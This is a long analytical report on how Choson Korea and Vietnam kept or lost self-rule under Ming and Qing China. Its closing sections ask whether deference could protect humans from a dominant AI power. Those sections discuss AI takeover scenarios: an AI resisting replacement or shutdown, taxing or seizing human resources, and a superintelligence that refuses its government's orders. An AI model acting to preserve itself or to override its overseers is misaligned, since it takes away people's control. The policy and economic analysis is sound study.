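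Then Hong Taiji declared himself emperor. The Koreans could call a Manchu ruler their brother, but they already recognized the Ming emperor in Beijing. At the ceremony on 15 May 1636, the Korean envoy Na Tokhon and his companions refused to prostrate themselves. By then the Manchus had intercepted a decree in which Injo's court told its officials to prepare for a break with them.

The Koreans spent the rest of the year trying to prevent a war. Bumjin Koo, in *The Qing's Military Deception and Manipulation of the Qing Veritable Records*, argues that they could not have succeeded. The Manchus were waiting for winter, when their army could move fast. In November they gave a visiting Korean interpreter a false date for the invasion, which encouraged his government to think it still had time. Their army set out on 28 December.

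The official Qing chronicle gives a more flattering account, in which Hong Taiji gave Na an ultimatum in May and allowed Choson months to repent. Bumjin Koo finds no trace of the ultimatum in Na's diary, in the older Manchu archive or in the letters the two sides exchanged during the war. He concludes, on what seems very strong evidence, that later editors made it up. A more deferential answer might have saved Korea if the ultimatum had been genuine, but if Koo is right, it was too late for one well before the Koreans knew it.

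Submitting earlier might not have been enough either. The Manchus wanted ships and soldiers as well as prostrations, so submitting to them meant joining a war against the Ming.

### Life under the 1637 terms

Injo held out in a mountain fortress for about six weeks, then surrendered and performed the full kotow before Hong Taiji on the bank of the Han River. The ritual humiliated Injo, but Hong Taiji needed a king who could make Koreans obey, so he began restoring Injo's rank at the meal that followed by seating him above the highest Manchu princes.

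The Fandom and Wikipedia articles titled *Qing invasion of Joseon* list the terms, which were much harsher than any the Ming had imposed. The terms became easier to bear once the Qing had taken China.

| What Choson had to do | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Give up its Ming seal, patent and era name, and use the Qing calendar | It complied in official letters, but many Koreans privately kept using Ming dates |
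| Send Injo's two eldest sons and relatives of his ministers as hostages | The princes went home after the Qing took Beijing |
| Supply troops for Qing wars | It helped attack a Ming island base, and in the 1650s sent a few hundred men to fight the Russians |
| Pay tribute every year | The Qing reduced the amounts |
| Build no fortresses | It built a large one outside Seoul in 1711 |
| Return fugitives | It handed over only a small share of the Chinese refugees |

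Ejima Hisao (1972) traces the first reductions in Choson's yearly tribute to Hong Taiji's reign. According to Samurai Archives, the tribute no longer included gold or silver after 1729. Kimura Taku, in an article on Chinese settlers in Korea, explains that the Manchus were short of labour and wanted back the many Chinese who had fled from Liaodong to Korea in the early seventeenth century. Choson stalled for years and returned very few.

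The terms took away Choson's foreign policy and much of its ability to defend itself, but left its king, officials, taxes and courts in place. Injo kept his government after losing because it was useful to his conquerors. The Manchus needed their men for China, and a defeated king whose sons were hostages could deliver grain and soldiers more easily than a Manchu garrison could collect them. In the Vietnamese pattern, by contrast, the winner apologised and kept what he had won.

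Korean self-rule therefore depended on Manchu plans. If the Manchus had failed in China, they might have settled for Korea, as Amin had wanted to do ten years earlier. Instead they succeeded in 1644, and most of their reasons for pressing Choson disappeared. Soon there was no Ming army for Koreans to help fight, and the Qing were collecting taxes from one of the richest countries in the world.

The younger hostage prince became King Hyojong in 1649 and planned a war of revenge but never launched it. Later kings found safer ways to show loyalty to the Ming. In 1704 King Sukchong built an altar in the palace grounds for sacrifices to the Wanli emperor, who had sent the army against Hideyoshi. King Yongjo added the first and last Ming emperors in 1749. Kimura describes how Yongjo also created an official category of "descendants of Chinese", many of whose ancestors were Ming soldiers or refugees.

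The altar is good evidence of how far self-rule extended. A suzerain with its own officials in Seoul would almost certainly have noticed regular sacrifices to the dynasty it had overthrown. In 1865 Korea's regent closed a separate shrine to the Ming emperors, but he did so because the scholars who ran it had become too powerful for his liking, and the Qing had nothing to do with it.

### Choosing a superior

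Choson's deference to the Ming hardly changed between 1392 and 1636, but over that time the Ming went from being the rising power in the region to a falling one. Deference had once kept a Chinese army out of Korea, but in 1636 it helped to provoke a Manchu invasion.

Some weak states managed the change better. Koryo had switched from the Song to the Liao after a single invasion. After a Japanese lord took control of Ryukyu in 1609, it kept paying tribute to China and hid the Japanese control from the Chinese. But Ryukyu's two superiors weren't at war with each other, so neither asked it to fight the other.

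Choson found it harder to change sides, partly because its loyalty was sincere. Koreans who believed that the Ming emperor was the only rightful one, and who remembered Ming help against the Japanese invasion of 1592, couldn't easily shift their loyalty to the Manchus. Injo also couldn't copy his uncle's policy without undermining his own claim to the throne, because he had justified his coup by accusing his uncle of disloyalty to the Ming.

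Kwanghaegun's hedging between the Ming and the Manchus looks wise in hindsight, but it might only have delayed the choice between them. Mi-ryung Song describes relations with the Manchus as fairly stable until Nurhaci died in 1626, though that period includes three years of Injo's reign, so Kwanghaegun's policy may not explain all of the stability. He also never had to deal with Hong Taiji or with a famine as bad as the one that preceded the invasion.

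The right choice was also not obvious at the time. In 1636 the Ming still ruled China, and their subjects vastly outnumbered the Manchus. If Choson had joined the Manchus that spring and the Ming had recovered, it would have faced an angry Ming emperor with a strong reason to invade. Beijing fell eight years later, first to Chinese rebels and then to the Manchus.

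## Where Chinese restraint came from and where it ended

After 1637 Korea could not have stopped the Qing from ruling it directly. Vietnam had beaten Chinese armies, but it couldn't count on beating the next one. So both countries depended, to some degree, on each emperor deciding to leave them alone. The founder of the Ming had tried to make that decision for all his successors.

### The founder's list

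The Hongwu emperor completed the first version of a book of instructions for his descendants in 1373 and issued the final version in 1395. In it he named fifteen countries they should not invade, including Korea, Vietnam, Japan, Ryukyu, Siam and Java. Kang and colleagues mention the list as a sign that Vietnam's tributary status helped check Chinese expansion.

The Ming founder gave different reasons for restraint. He wrote that these countries lay behind mountains and seas, that their land could not supply China, and that their people would be no use as subjects. He feared that a later emperor would trust in China's wealth and start a war for what *The Mandate of Heaven and The Great Ming Code*, a study of early Ming law, calls "momentary martial glory". Against the Mongols, however, he wanted picked troops ready on the northern frontier at all times.

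A country's loyalty had little to do with whether the founder put it on the list. He wrote beside Japan's name that its tribute was a sham and that he had broken off relations. He wrote beside Korea's that its ruling family had murdered four kings, an accusation that Choson spent most of the next two centuries trying to correct. He still told his heirs to leave both countries alone. The list is therefore better evidence for the cost argument than for Kang's.

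The founder didn't always follow his own advice. He threatened Korea with war in 1394, the year before he finished the list. In 1369 he wrote to Yunnan, then under a Mongol prince, and treated it as a separate country, but by 1382 his armies had conquered it. And he forbade only unprovoked attacks, which left each emperor to decide what counted as a provocation.

### A rule without an enforcer

The founder died in 1398, and four years later his son, the Yongle emperor, took the throne by force from the founder's chosen heir. Yongle justified his rebellion by citing the same book of instructions, which let princes act against wicked ministers, and he later invaded Vietnam.

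He could do this without rejecting his father's rule, because the ambush of 1406 and the Ho family's other offences let him say that Vietnam had provoked him. *Perpetual Happiness*, a biography of Yongle, describes the banquet at which he told his troops that he wanted only the Ho rulers and their followers. He forbade the soldiers to loot, take women or disturb graves. Within a year he had made the country a province, which he hoped to develop as the Ming were developing Yunnan. He also took goods from it, including sandalwood, tropical feathers and, in most years from 1416, 10,000 fans.

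The founder had ordered that any official who proposed changing his rules be treated as a traitor, but nobody could punish an emperor who broke them. An official who thought the war broke the rules had to say so to the emperor, who could have him executed.

In 1426 Yongle's grandson, the Xuande emperor, cited the founder's instructions when he told his ministers that he would like Vietnam to become a self-governing tributary again. The Ming were losing the war by then, so the instructions helped him defend a decision he had good reason to make anyway.

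They helped officials too. When the Ming court argued about invading Vietnam in the 1530s, Tang Zhou included the founder's ban among his seven reasons for staying out. This probably made the war harder to justify, but the emperor still made the decision. After Mac Dang Dung surrendered at the border, his nephew had to carry the plea for mercy to Beijing, as Yamazaki describes, and the emperor did not recognise the Mac until the following year.

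The Han dynasty had already shown that one emperor's restraint did little to bind later ones. In 196 BC its founder chose not to send troops against Nam Viet, a kingdom covering northern Vietnam and part of southern China, and instead sent an envoy to invest its ruler as king. The Han also made the ruler of Wiman Choson, in northern Korea, an "outer vassal" who would guard the frontier. *The Chinese Tributary System and Traditional International Order in East Asia* (Chen 2019) treats both arrangements as early examples of tributary relations. Emperor Wu ended them by annexing Nam Viet in 111 BC and Wiman Choson in 108 BC.

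Each conquest followed a violent quarrel with the Han, but earlier emperors had also faced quarrels on their borders. Hui thinks Emperor Wu gave up coexistence with the Xiongnu, the main power on the steppe, once the Han had become strong enough to fight them. That growth in strength would also help explain why the Han conquered the two vassals.

### Neighbours that China absorbed

The Ming distinguished foreign countries from the peoples they regarded as barbarians inside the empire. According to *The Mandate of Heaven and The Great Ming Code*, the court governed many of these peoples, especially in the south-west, through native chieftains. It gave the chieftains titles and let them keep considerable authority, but it also stationed troops in their regions and collected taxes as well as tribute. One such chieftain held Siming, a prefecture that had a land dispute with Vietnam. In 1397 the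 Ming founder refused to fight over the dispute, which he saw as a quarrel between two barbarian peoples, even though he ruled one of them.

Formally, a chieftain's position was much like a Korean king's. Each took his title from the emperor and sent him tribute. The difference was that the court could usually enforce its wishes on a chieftain.

*Ming China and Southeast Asia in the 15th Century* (Wade 2004) describes how the Ming exploited the upland Tai polities of Southeast Asia and later incorporated them. The largest was Luchuan, on the border between Yunnan and Burma. The Ming split it into smaller chieftaincies and gave each ruler his own title. One of these was Mu-bang, whose late silver payment the Xuande emperor forgave in 1428. When Luchuan's rulers tried to recover their lost land, the Ming sent several large armies against them between 1436 and 1449.

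The court could also intervene through succession, because each chieftain's heir needed its approval. From 1503, heirs had to attend a Confucian school first. If rivals fought over the post, or a chieftain caused trouble, the court could abolish the post and send an ordinary magistrate, who came from elsewhere and served a fixed term. In 1413 the Ming did this to two feuding chieftains and created the new province of Guizhou around their land.

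The Qing did the same on a much larger scale from 1726, under the governor-general Ortai. When people in Guizhou rebelled in 1735, Qing troops killed more than 17,000 of them and destroyed over a thousand settlements, by the Qing's own count. Korean and Vietnamese rulers also needed imperial approval for their heirs, so investiture alone can't have protected them from the same treatment.

The Zunghars, Mongols who had built a state in what is now northern Xinjiang, lost far more than self-rule. They fought the Qing on and off from 1690. The two sides agreed to a truce in about 1739, after which the Zunghars sent trading embassies that the Qing recorded as tribute missions. The Zunghar ruler died in 1745, and his relatives began fighting over the succession.

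Amursana, one of the losers, fled to the Qing and asked for help. In 1755 the Qianlong emperor sent him back with an army, which took the country with very little fighting. Qianlong meant to divide it among four khans, each subordinate to him. Amursana wanted to rule all of it and rebelled, and Qianlong eventually ordered his generals to exterminate the Zunghars.

Hui refers to "genocidal violence" against 600,000 people. That figure is close to common estimates of the whole Zunghar population, and Qing soldiers did not kill all of them. Wei Yuan, a nineteenth-century Chinese historian, thought that smallpox killed about four in ten, Qing troops killed three in ten, and two in ten fled to Russian or Kazakh territory. Even by his estimate, very few Zunghars remained in their own country.

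### Who kept self-rule

The table compares four possible reasons why China absorbed some neighbours and not others: distance, culture, threat and the value of the land to Chinese settlers. The distances are approximate, measured in a straight line from Beijing to Seoul, Hanoi, Burma's old capital at Ava, Guizhou's capital and the Ili valley in Xinjiang. The other entries are rough judgements.

| Polity | Distance | Confucian government | Threat to China | Room for settlers | Outcome |
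|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 950 km | Yes | Low after 1644 | Little | Kept self-rule until the 1880s |
| Vietnam | 2,300 km | Yes | Low | Little | Lost self-rule in 1407, regained it in 1427 |
| Burma | 2,800 km | No | Moderate, on the border | Little | Kept self-rule after Qing invasions failed |
| Guizhou chieftaincies | 1,700 km | Mostly no | Low | Much | Lost self-rule gradually |
| Zunghars | 2,900 km | No | High | Some | Destroyed in the 1750s |

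Distance from Beijing explains the least, since the closest of the five kept its government and the farthest lost everything. Mountains, roads and food supplies affected how far an army could go, but they didn't save the Zunghars.

Confucian culture doesn't seem to explain which kingdoms kept their self-rule, even though the two Confucian kingdoms survived. Burma was a Buddhist kingdom with no Confucian bureaucracy, and it kept its self-rule by defeating a series of Qing invasions between 1765 and 1769. Vietnam's Confucian government didn't keep the Ming out in 1406.

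Culture may have had more influence on how China treated the people it had defeated. Hui argues that Chinese writers had long described steppe peoples as having "human faces but animal hearts", which made mass killing easier to accept when the balance of power changed. She also criticises Kang for describing the destruction of the Zunghars as part of a natural process of ordering wild areas. The Zunghars had a government, so calling their country wild hardly explains why the Qing destroyed it.

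The value of land is an explanation that fits the south-west, where Chinese farmers moved into Guizhou and Yunnan in large numbers and the Qing needed Yunnan's copper for coins. Korea and the Red River delta were already full of farmers with landlords and tax collectors of their own. The explanation fits Xinjiang less well, because although the Qing settled farmers there after the conquest, they also had to send silver from other provinces to pay the garrisons.

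Threat best explains how the Qing treated the Zunghars. It also explains why the Qing were harsh towards Korea in 1637, when Korea supported the Ming, and relaxed after 1644, when the Ming had fallen. It doesn't explain what happened in Guizhou, where the chieftains were at most a local nuisance.

The most likely explanation is that China attacked dangerous neighbours when it could beat them, and took over weak ones when it wanted their land. For most of the Qing period Korea was neither dangerous nor worth the trouble of governing, and Vietnam and Burma were too hard to hold. Five cases can't prove this, and after a war it is easy to assume that the loser had looked threatening. But the explanation does imply that the Qing would interfere in Korea if the country became dangerous to them, even if the Koreans had done nothing disloyal, and this happened in the 1880s.

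### A dependency that governed itself

In 1866 Choson Korea executed nine French missionaries, and France wanted to know whether China was responsible. The Zongli Yamen, the foreign office the Qing had set up in 1861, had already told French diplomats that Korea was a dependency but ran its own affairs. The French representative in Beijing replied that China therefore had no right to object to what France did in Korea. French forces attacked the island of Kanghwa but left after several weeks of Korean resistance.

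The Americans received much the same answer in 1871, when they wanted to negotiate over a merchant ship that Koreans had burned. The Yamen said that Korea was subordinate to China but decided for itself on government, religion and laws. The Americans also attacked Kanghwa. They killed more than two hundred Koreans and went home without a treaty.

The Yamen's answer was a fair description of the previous two centuries. It was also convenient, because British and French troops had occupied Beijing in 1860 and the Qing didn't want another Western power holding them responsible for something the Koreans had done.

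Japan made better use of the Qing's answer about Korea's status. After a Japanese warship clashed with Korean shore batteries in 1875, a Japanese envoy went to Beijing to ask about it, and the Qing repeated that Korea was a self-governing dependency. Early in 1876 Japan pressed Choson into a treaty whose opening article described Korea as a self-governing country with the same sovereign rights as Japan. The Japanese took this to mean that Korea was independent. The Qing could read the Chinese words for "self-governing" as half of their usual formula, and they raised no serious objection.

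European law left the matter open too. The American jurist Henry Wheaton, whose textbook appeared in Chinese in 1864, held that paying tribute did not in itself deprive a state of sovereignty. Sovereignty depended on how far the relationship limited the state's freedom. By that test Korea had been close to sovereign for two centuries, though the Qing could make it less so by interfering more.

### Two tributaries that China could not protect

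The Qing began to interfere partly because of what happened to Ryukyu. Chen dates Ryukyu's first tribute to 1372, and the Ming and Qing expected a mission every two years. Ryukyu had also obeyed the lords of Satsuma, in southern Japan, since 1609. Its kings deferred to both China and Satsuma for more than 250 years, until a new government in Tokyo decided it wanted a clear border.

In 1871 a storm drove a Ryukyuan ship onto Taiwan, where local people killed fifty-four of those on board. The Qing told Japan that the killers lived beyond their administration. Japan sent troops to Taiwan in 1874, saying that somebody had to punish the killers. To end the crisis, the Qing paid compensation and agreed that Japan had acted to protect its own subjects. Because the victims were Ryukyuans, this badly damaged China's claim to Ryukyu.

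Japan ordered Ryukyu to stop sending tribute in 1875. In 1879 it sent several hundred soldiers and police to the royal palace, took the king to Tokyo and turned his country into Okinawa prefecture. Ryukyuan officials went to China and begged for help. When none came, one of them killed himself in Beijing.

The Qing minister in Tokyo wanted to send warships in the dispute with Japan over Ryukyu, which had been one of China's most dependable tributaries. Li Hongzhang, the governor-general who handled most of China's dealings with Japan and Korea, thought it pointless to fight over a small country's trifling tribute. He put little value on Ryukyu's deference once keeping it might mean a naval war. In 1880 diplomats drafted a deal that would have given China the southernmost islands and Japan the rest, but the Qing never ratified it.

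The Qing did fight for Vietnam. France had taken the south of the country by 1867, and in an 1874 treaty France declared Vietnam's ruler independent of every foreign power, much as Japan would do for Korea two years later. The ruler kept sending tribute to Beijing and asked the Qing for help. When French forces moved into the north in the early 1880s, Qing troops crossed the border to oppose them.

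In June 1884 France imposed a protectorate on the Vietnamese court. At the signing in Hue, officials melted down the seal that the Qing had given Nguyen Phuc Anh at his investiture. France and China went to war that August. The French destroyed a Chinese fleet at Fuzhou in less than an hour. But Qing troops won an important battle in March 1885 near the Zhennan Pass, where Mac Dang Dung had once surrendered. News of the French retreat brought down the government in Paris.

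The Qing made peace anyway because they were short of money and worried about Japan's activities in Korea. In the treaty of June 1885 they accepted French control of Vietnam, and France promised that relations between Vietnam and China would not injure China's dignity.

Chen points out that Chinese courts helped tributaries in danger, but the tributaries never formed an alliance around China. Korea owed nothing to Vietnam, and neither owed anything to Ryukyu. Each depended on China alone for protection. That had been enough against Hideyoshi, whom the Ming could fight on land near their own border, but it was much less useful against navies that could attack China itself.

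A tributary's location also mattered. The Qing abandoned Ryukyu without fighting, but they fought for Vietnam, which bordered southern China. Korea was closer still to Beijing.

### From disclaiming control to exercising it

After China lost Ryukyu, Li Hongzhang encouraged Korea to sign treaties with Western states, hoping that they would balance Japan. He negotiated much of the American treaty of 1882 in China and wanted an article stating that Korea was a dependency of China that governed itself. When the Americans refused, the king of Korea made the statement in a separate letter to their president. The Qing were now using a description that had helped them avoid responsibility for Korea eleven years earlier to establish a right to be consulted.

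That July, unpaid soldiers rioted in Seoul, attacked the Japanese legation and restored to power the king's father, who as regent had closed the Ming shrine in 1865. Korean envoys in China asked for help, and the Qing sent about 3,000 troops. Their officers invited the king's father to their camp, seized him and held him in China for three years. The troops stayed in Korea, where the Qing had not sent an army since the 1630s.

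The trade rules that Li drew up in the autumn turned the old ranking into commercial advantages. In the preamble he described Korea as a longstanding dependency and the rules as a favour that other countries could not claim. Chinese merchants could trade in Seoul. Chinese officials would try Chinese defendants in Korea, but Koreans in China had no matching right to be tried by Korean officials. The rules also gave Li, the governor-general of one Chinese province, the same rank as the Korean king.

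These privileges were far more like those Western states had forced on China than anything in the Qing statutes on tribute. For centuries Korean envoys had knelt in China while Korea kept its own courts. Li now cited this ritual submission as a reason for Chinese officials to try cases in Korea.

Some Korean reformers wanted to end the tributary relationship. In December 1884 a group of them seized the palace with the help of Japanese legation guards and announced that Korea would stop paying tribute. Yuan Shikai, a young officer with the Chinese garrison, attacked the palace and ended the coup within three days. The following April, China and Japan agreed to withdraw their troops and to tell each other before sending any back.

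The garrison left, but Yuan returned that autumn as China's resident in Seoul. He was twenty-six and stayed for nearly nine years. He tried to stop Korea from borrowing abroad without Chinese consent and helped keep its telegraph lines under Chinese management. In 1886 he suspected the king of seeking Russian protection and urged Li to depose him, but Li did not.

Choson tried to use what remained of its self-rule. In 1887 the king appointed a minister to Washington, and the Qing insisted that the minister report first to the Chinese legation, give way to Chinese diplomats in public and consult them on important business. The minister ignored these conditions on arrival, and Yuan pressed the king until the king recalled him. Owen Denny, an American whom Li had recommended as the king's adviser, grew so annoyed with Yuan that he published a pamphlet in 1888 arguing that a tributary could still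 be a sovereign state.

The king still appointed his own ministers and Korean magistrates still collected taxes, so this was not direct rule. But a foreign official in the capital was now interfering with the country's diplomacy, finances and choice of ruler. Korea's formal status had not changed since 1866, and its envoys still performed the same ceremonies in Beijing, but the Qing now stressed the word "dependency" rather than "governs itself".

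In 1894 a peasant rebellion broke out in Korea, and the king asked for Chinese troops. The Qing informed Japan, as they had agreed to do, that they were sending an army to protect a tributary in the customary way. Japan answered that it had never recognised Korea as China's tributary. It sent a larger army, captured the royal palace in July and made the Korean government turn against China. By the following spring it had beaten the Qing on land and at sea.

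In the treaty of Shimonoseki, signed on 17 April 1895, the Qing recognised Korea's full independence and agreed that all tribute and ceremonies of submission to China would end. Two years later Korea's king took the title of emperor, which no Choson ruler had used before. Korea now had its highest formal rank since the dynasty began, while Japan and Russia were competing to control it.

### Was the order destroyed from outside?

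Kang could reply that none of this counts against his theory. He and his colleagues write that nobody challenged the intellectual basis of the tributary order until the Western powers arrived. On this view, the Qing left Korea alone as long as the old rules applied. The Qing took control only when steamships, Western treaties and Japanese expansion had made those rules unworkable.

The Qing kept no troops in Korea for about 245 years after the king's surrender, then sent them within three years of losing Ryukyu. Many of their methods were also new, including exclusive courts, foreign advisers and a resident in the capital. But even in the 1880s they did not annex Korea. In 1882 Zhang Jian, a Chinese official serving with the army in Korea, suggested making the kingdom a Chinese province, as the Han had done with northern Korea two thousand years before. Li rejected the idea. Respect for an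 old tributary may have influenced him, but annexing Korea would also have risked war with Japan and perhaps Russia.

But outside pressure can't explain the earlier failures of restraint. No Western power pushed Yongle to invade Vietnam. Japan also challenged China's position before the West did. Chen describes how Hideyoshi demanded tribute from Ryukyu in 1588 and from Luzon, in the Philippines, in 1591, as he tried to build an order led by Japan. The Ming stopped him because they were still strong enough to fight a long war in Korea.

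Kang's reply also fits poorly with his broader view of history. He told ChinaTalk that East Asian dynasties, including the Qing, nearly always fell for internal reasons rather than because of foreign invasion. The order they led may still have ended for a different reason, but the Qing faced France and Japan after decades of huge rebellions at home had emptied the treasury and left much of the army under provincial commanders. A richer and more united China might have kept its tributaries for longer.

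The harder problem for Kang is how the Qing treated Korea once they felt threatened. Choson had not rebelled, missed its tribute or claimed to be China's equal. Its king wrote to the American president to confirm that he was a Chinese dependent. If the shared rules had restrained the Qing, they should have been least likely to break them with such a loyal tributary. Foreign pressure gave the Qing a reason to want control of Korea, and Korea's long record of deference did not stop them from taking it.

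## Whether deference to AI powers could buy humans self-rule

Humans who deferred to a much stronger AI power would have nothing to bind it if its priorities changed. Korea had the same problem with China, though it might be worse with an AI power.

If the AI power is a state, people still make the decisions on both sides, but if it is an AI system, all humans are in the weaker position. Most writers on either case have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. Very few of them discuss the tributary order, so the comparisons with Korea and Vietnam below are this report's inferences from the history.

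### Weaker states and a dominant patron

A 2026 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that US companies will build superintelligence in data centres under US jurisdiction. It describes a scenario in which the United States produces as much as 99% of the world's output. Countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would then be far weaker compared with the United States than Choson Korea was compared with Ming China.

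One option for such a country is to pick a superpower early and back it loyally. A group of AI forecasters calls this the "Vassal's Wager" and thinks it is a poor bet. It succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, and avoids a ruinous war with a rival that attacks because it is about to lose the race. If each of these had an independent 50% chance, all three would happen one time in eight.

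The forecasters think the ally would lose its autonomy even if its patron won. They expect the leader's advantage to keep growing once AI does most of the work of improving AI, so the ally would have no recourse if the winner violated its sovereignty. They are much less sure what would happen if progress stalled before that point.

Choson took a similar risk in backing the Ming. The Manchus defeated it but left its government in place because they found it useful. A state whose AI could do most kinds of work would need much less from a defeated enemy or a loyal ally.

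The Forethought author therefore wants weaker states to keep some leverage. Because the United States needs their help against China, they should insist on access to the best AI in return. They could host data centres, invest in the leading companies, and use AI so widely that a company would lose a lot of money by cutting them off. Access alone might be enough to keep them prosperous, because AI creates value only when combined with factories, workers and expertise, most of which are outside the United States.

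The plan also includes threats. If the United States refused access, these countries would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy US data centres if the Americans broke the deal.

Changing sides worked for Koryo, but Choson's ties to the Ming helped provoke a Manchu invasion. A threat to defect is useful only if the patron would rather make concessions to keep an ally than punish it for wavering.

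### A superintelligence that refuses

The author's backup plan is for weaker states to demand a superintelligence that would refuse to help the United States crush them. Americans could still become as rich as they liked, but their superintelligence would not attack other countries or interfere in how they are governed.

On the optimistic view, the United States would give up very little, since seizing other countries isn't an important goal for it. In return, it would get their cooperation and wouldn't have to worry about attacks on its data centres. Kang says something similar about emperors who had no wish to annex Korea. The difficulty in both cases is that a later government might want something different.

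To bind later governments, the AI would have to keep refusing no matter what they did. They could try to retrain it, switch it off, build a stronger one without the restriction, change the law, or send soldiers to destroy its data centres. If any of these worked, the promise would last only as long as Washington wanted to keep it. The author concludes that a binding promise would require the United States to permanently hand military and political power to AI, which Americans might well consider insane.

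Other countries would also struggle to check that the promise was binding. Inspectors might be able to confirm how a company had trained its AI, but they would also need to know whether the US government, with all its other AI systems, could overpower that AI. The author compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. The handover would probably be gradual, with no clear moment when humans lost the ability to reverse it.

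The Ming founder told his heirs not to invade Korea or Vietnam, but left nobody who could stop them. Forethought's plan seeks an enforcer that could stop such invasions, which today would have to be stronger than the US government. The plan would therefore protect weaker states from the US by making everyone, including Americans, depend on an AI system.

The author also suggests more modestly that weaker states could press now for transparency about the rules companies write for AI systems in the US government, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Washington could still change the rules, but would find it harder to do so quietly. The Ming founder's ban had a somewhat similar effect in the 1530s, when officials who opposed a war in Vietnam could cite it. This would be useful, but weaker states would still depend on who won the argument in Washington.

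### Would a selfish AI leave humans anything?

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, thinks a superintelligence might spare humans even if it didn't care about them. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step.

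In the first version, humans can still punish the AI with fines, limits on its electricity and computing power, or the loss of its internet access. The AI would most like to steal and go unpunished, but it would rather trade than steal and be punished, so it trades if it expects humans to punish theft. Humans will punish a theft only if doing so harms them less than putting up with it, so Thompson expects them to tolerate some small thefts.

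Thompson next considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. Humans can move some of their production to a rival's territory. If the local AI takes everything, the humans leave for good, so it may do better to take a smaller amount each year and keep them there. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

Rulers have often tried to stop their subjects from leaving for another ruler. In 1005 the Song and the Liao promised not to shelter each other's fugitives, and in 1637 the Qing made Choson agree to return runaways. Thompson accepts that rival AIs might collude too, which would leave humans trapped.

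In the third version, a single AI dominates and humans cannot escape it. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler who expects to tax people for a long time has a stake in their prosperity. If the AI takes everything today, people will have less reason or ability to produce tomorrow.

Call what the AI gets by taking everything once *G*, what it gets each year from a moderate tax *T*, and what it gets each year after the big theft *R*. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it puts on next year's income compared with this year's. Taxing for ever is worth *T* / (1 − *d*), while taking everything is worth *G* now plus *dR* / (1 − *d*) later. The AI therefore prefers to tax if

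*d* ≥ (*G* − *T*) / (*G* − *R*).

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Thompson.

| Case | *G* | *T* | *R* | Least patience needed (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0.5 |
| People produce more under a secure tax | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Machines replace some of the lost output | 100 | 60 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Machines replace enough to match the tax | 100 | 60 | 60 | No level is enough |

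Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. It might limit its own powers, for example by fixing its tax rate, if that encouraged people to produce more.

In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in future production. But it can't steal zinc that humans haven't produced yet. If humans produce only enough for themselves, stealing isn't worth the trouble, and an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's work on traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If the trade were worth 50 to the AI and ignoring humans were worth 30, the AI would pay in advance as long as it valued later delivery at least 60% as much as immediate delivery.

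Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once:

1. Humans can't credibly punish the AI.
2. They have nowhere else to go.
3. The AI cares too little about the future.

The protections are less independent than this suggests. In the version with rivals, an impatient AI still takes everything the first time, and humans escape to a rival only afterwards. An AI may also be impatient just when humans are strong enough to threaten it, because it might expect them to switch it off.

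Thompson's payoffs don't support his claim that humans do worse in each version. Humans lose something every year under the patient ruler. In the last version, they either trade on good terms or produce only for themselves while the AI ignores them, and both leave them better off than being taxed. This is partly because the AI in that version can't force them to work. Thompson discusses slavery separately and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these made its slaves more productive.

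Thompson asks whether an AI would take everything, not whether humans would keep their own laws and courts. Humans could survive and be well fed without governing themselves, as some slaves have. An AI might use human governments to collect what it wanted, as the Manchus used Korea's, or it might find it easier to collect resources such as zinc directly.

### If the AI needs nothing from us

The bottom two rows of the table show the main weakness in the argument. Thompson assumes that the AI earns less after taking everything, because human production falls. But if the AI could put its own machines on the land it had seized, its income might not fall, and might even exceed what a tax on humans would bring in. If it did, a more patient AI would have more reason to take everything, because it would care more about the extra income in later years.

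Thompson's answer relies on comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to leave a job to someone who is worse at it. Even if an AI were better than humans at producing zinc, it could leave that work to them if its computing power were worth more on harder problems. This is a good argument as long as humans don't use up something the AI needs more. But people need land, energy and food, and a job worth paying a human to do may still not be worth the resources it takes to keep the human alive.

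Thompson suggests that an AI that wants nothing humans own would have little reason to steal from them but might still do them enormous harm, for example through pollution. Humans could try to bribe it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

### Legal rights as a basis for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib (University of Houston) and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (University of Hong Kong) consider AIs that are strong enough to be dangerous but not to defeat humans easily. They think existing law pushes humans and such AIs towards conflict.

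At present an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If it shares 40% of the company's goals, the company would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives the company a reason to act first. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to conflict. Threatening to punish the AI adds little if it already expects the company to switch it off. A promise not to switch it off isn't credible, because the company would gain by breaking it.

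Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. But courts could enforce many small contracts, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. Each trade would make both sides better off, and both would lose all future trades if they went to war.

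War wastes resources even when the two sides don't trade. In one example, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning what remains, so each can expect an average of 40% of the original total from fighting. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave each more than 40%.

Trade doesn't guarantee peace, because each side may still attack if it thinks the other is about to. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs legal rights would signal that humans mean to cooperate. Tribute missions did something similar by showing each court that the other still accepted the arrangement.

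Their proposal is otherwise closer to the treaty of 1005 between the Song and the Liao than to tribute. An agreement between roughly equal powers can last a long time, as that one did, but it is in danger when one of them thinks it can win a war.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI that could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself, and had no use for their work, would have no reason to respect their contracts. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AI that humans consider for rights is that powerful.

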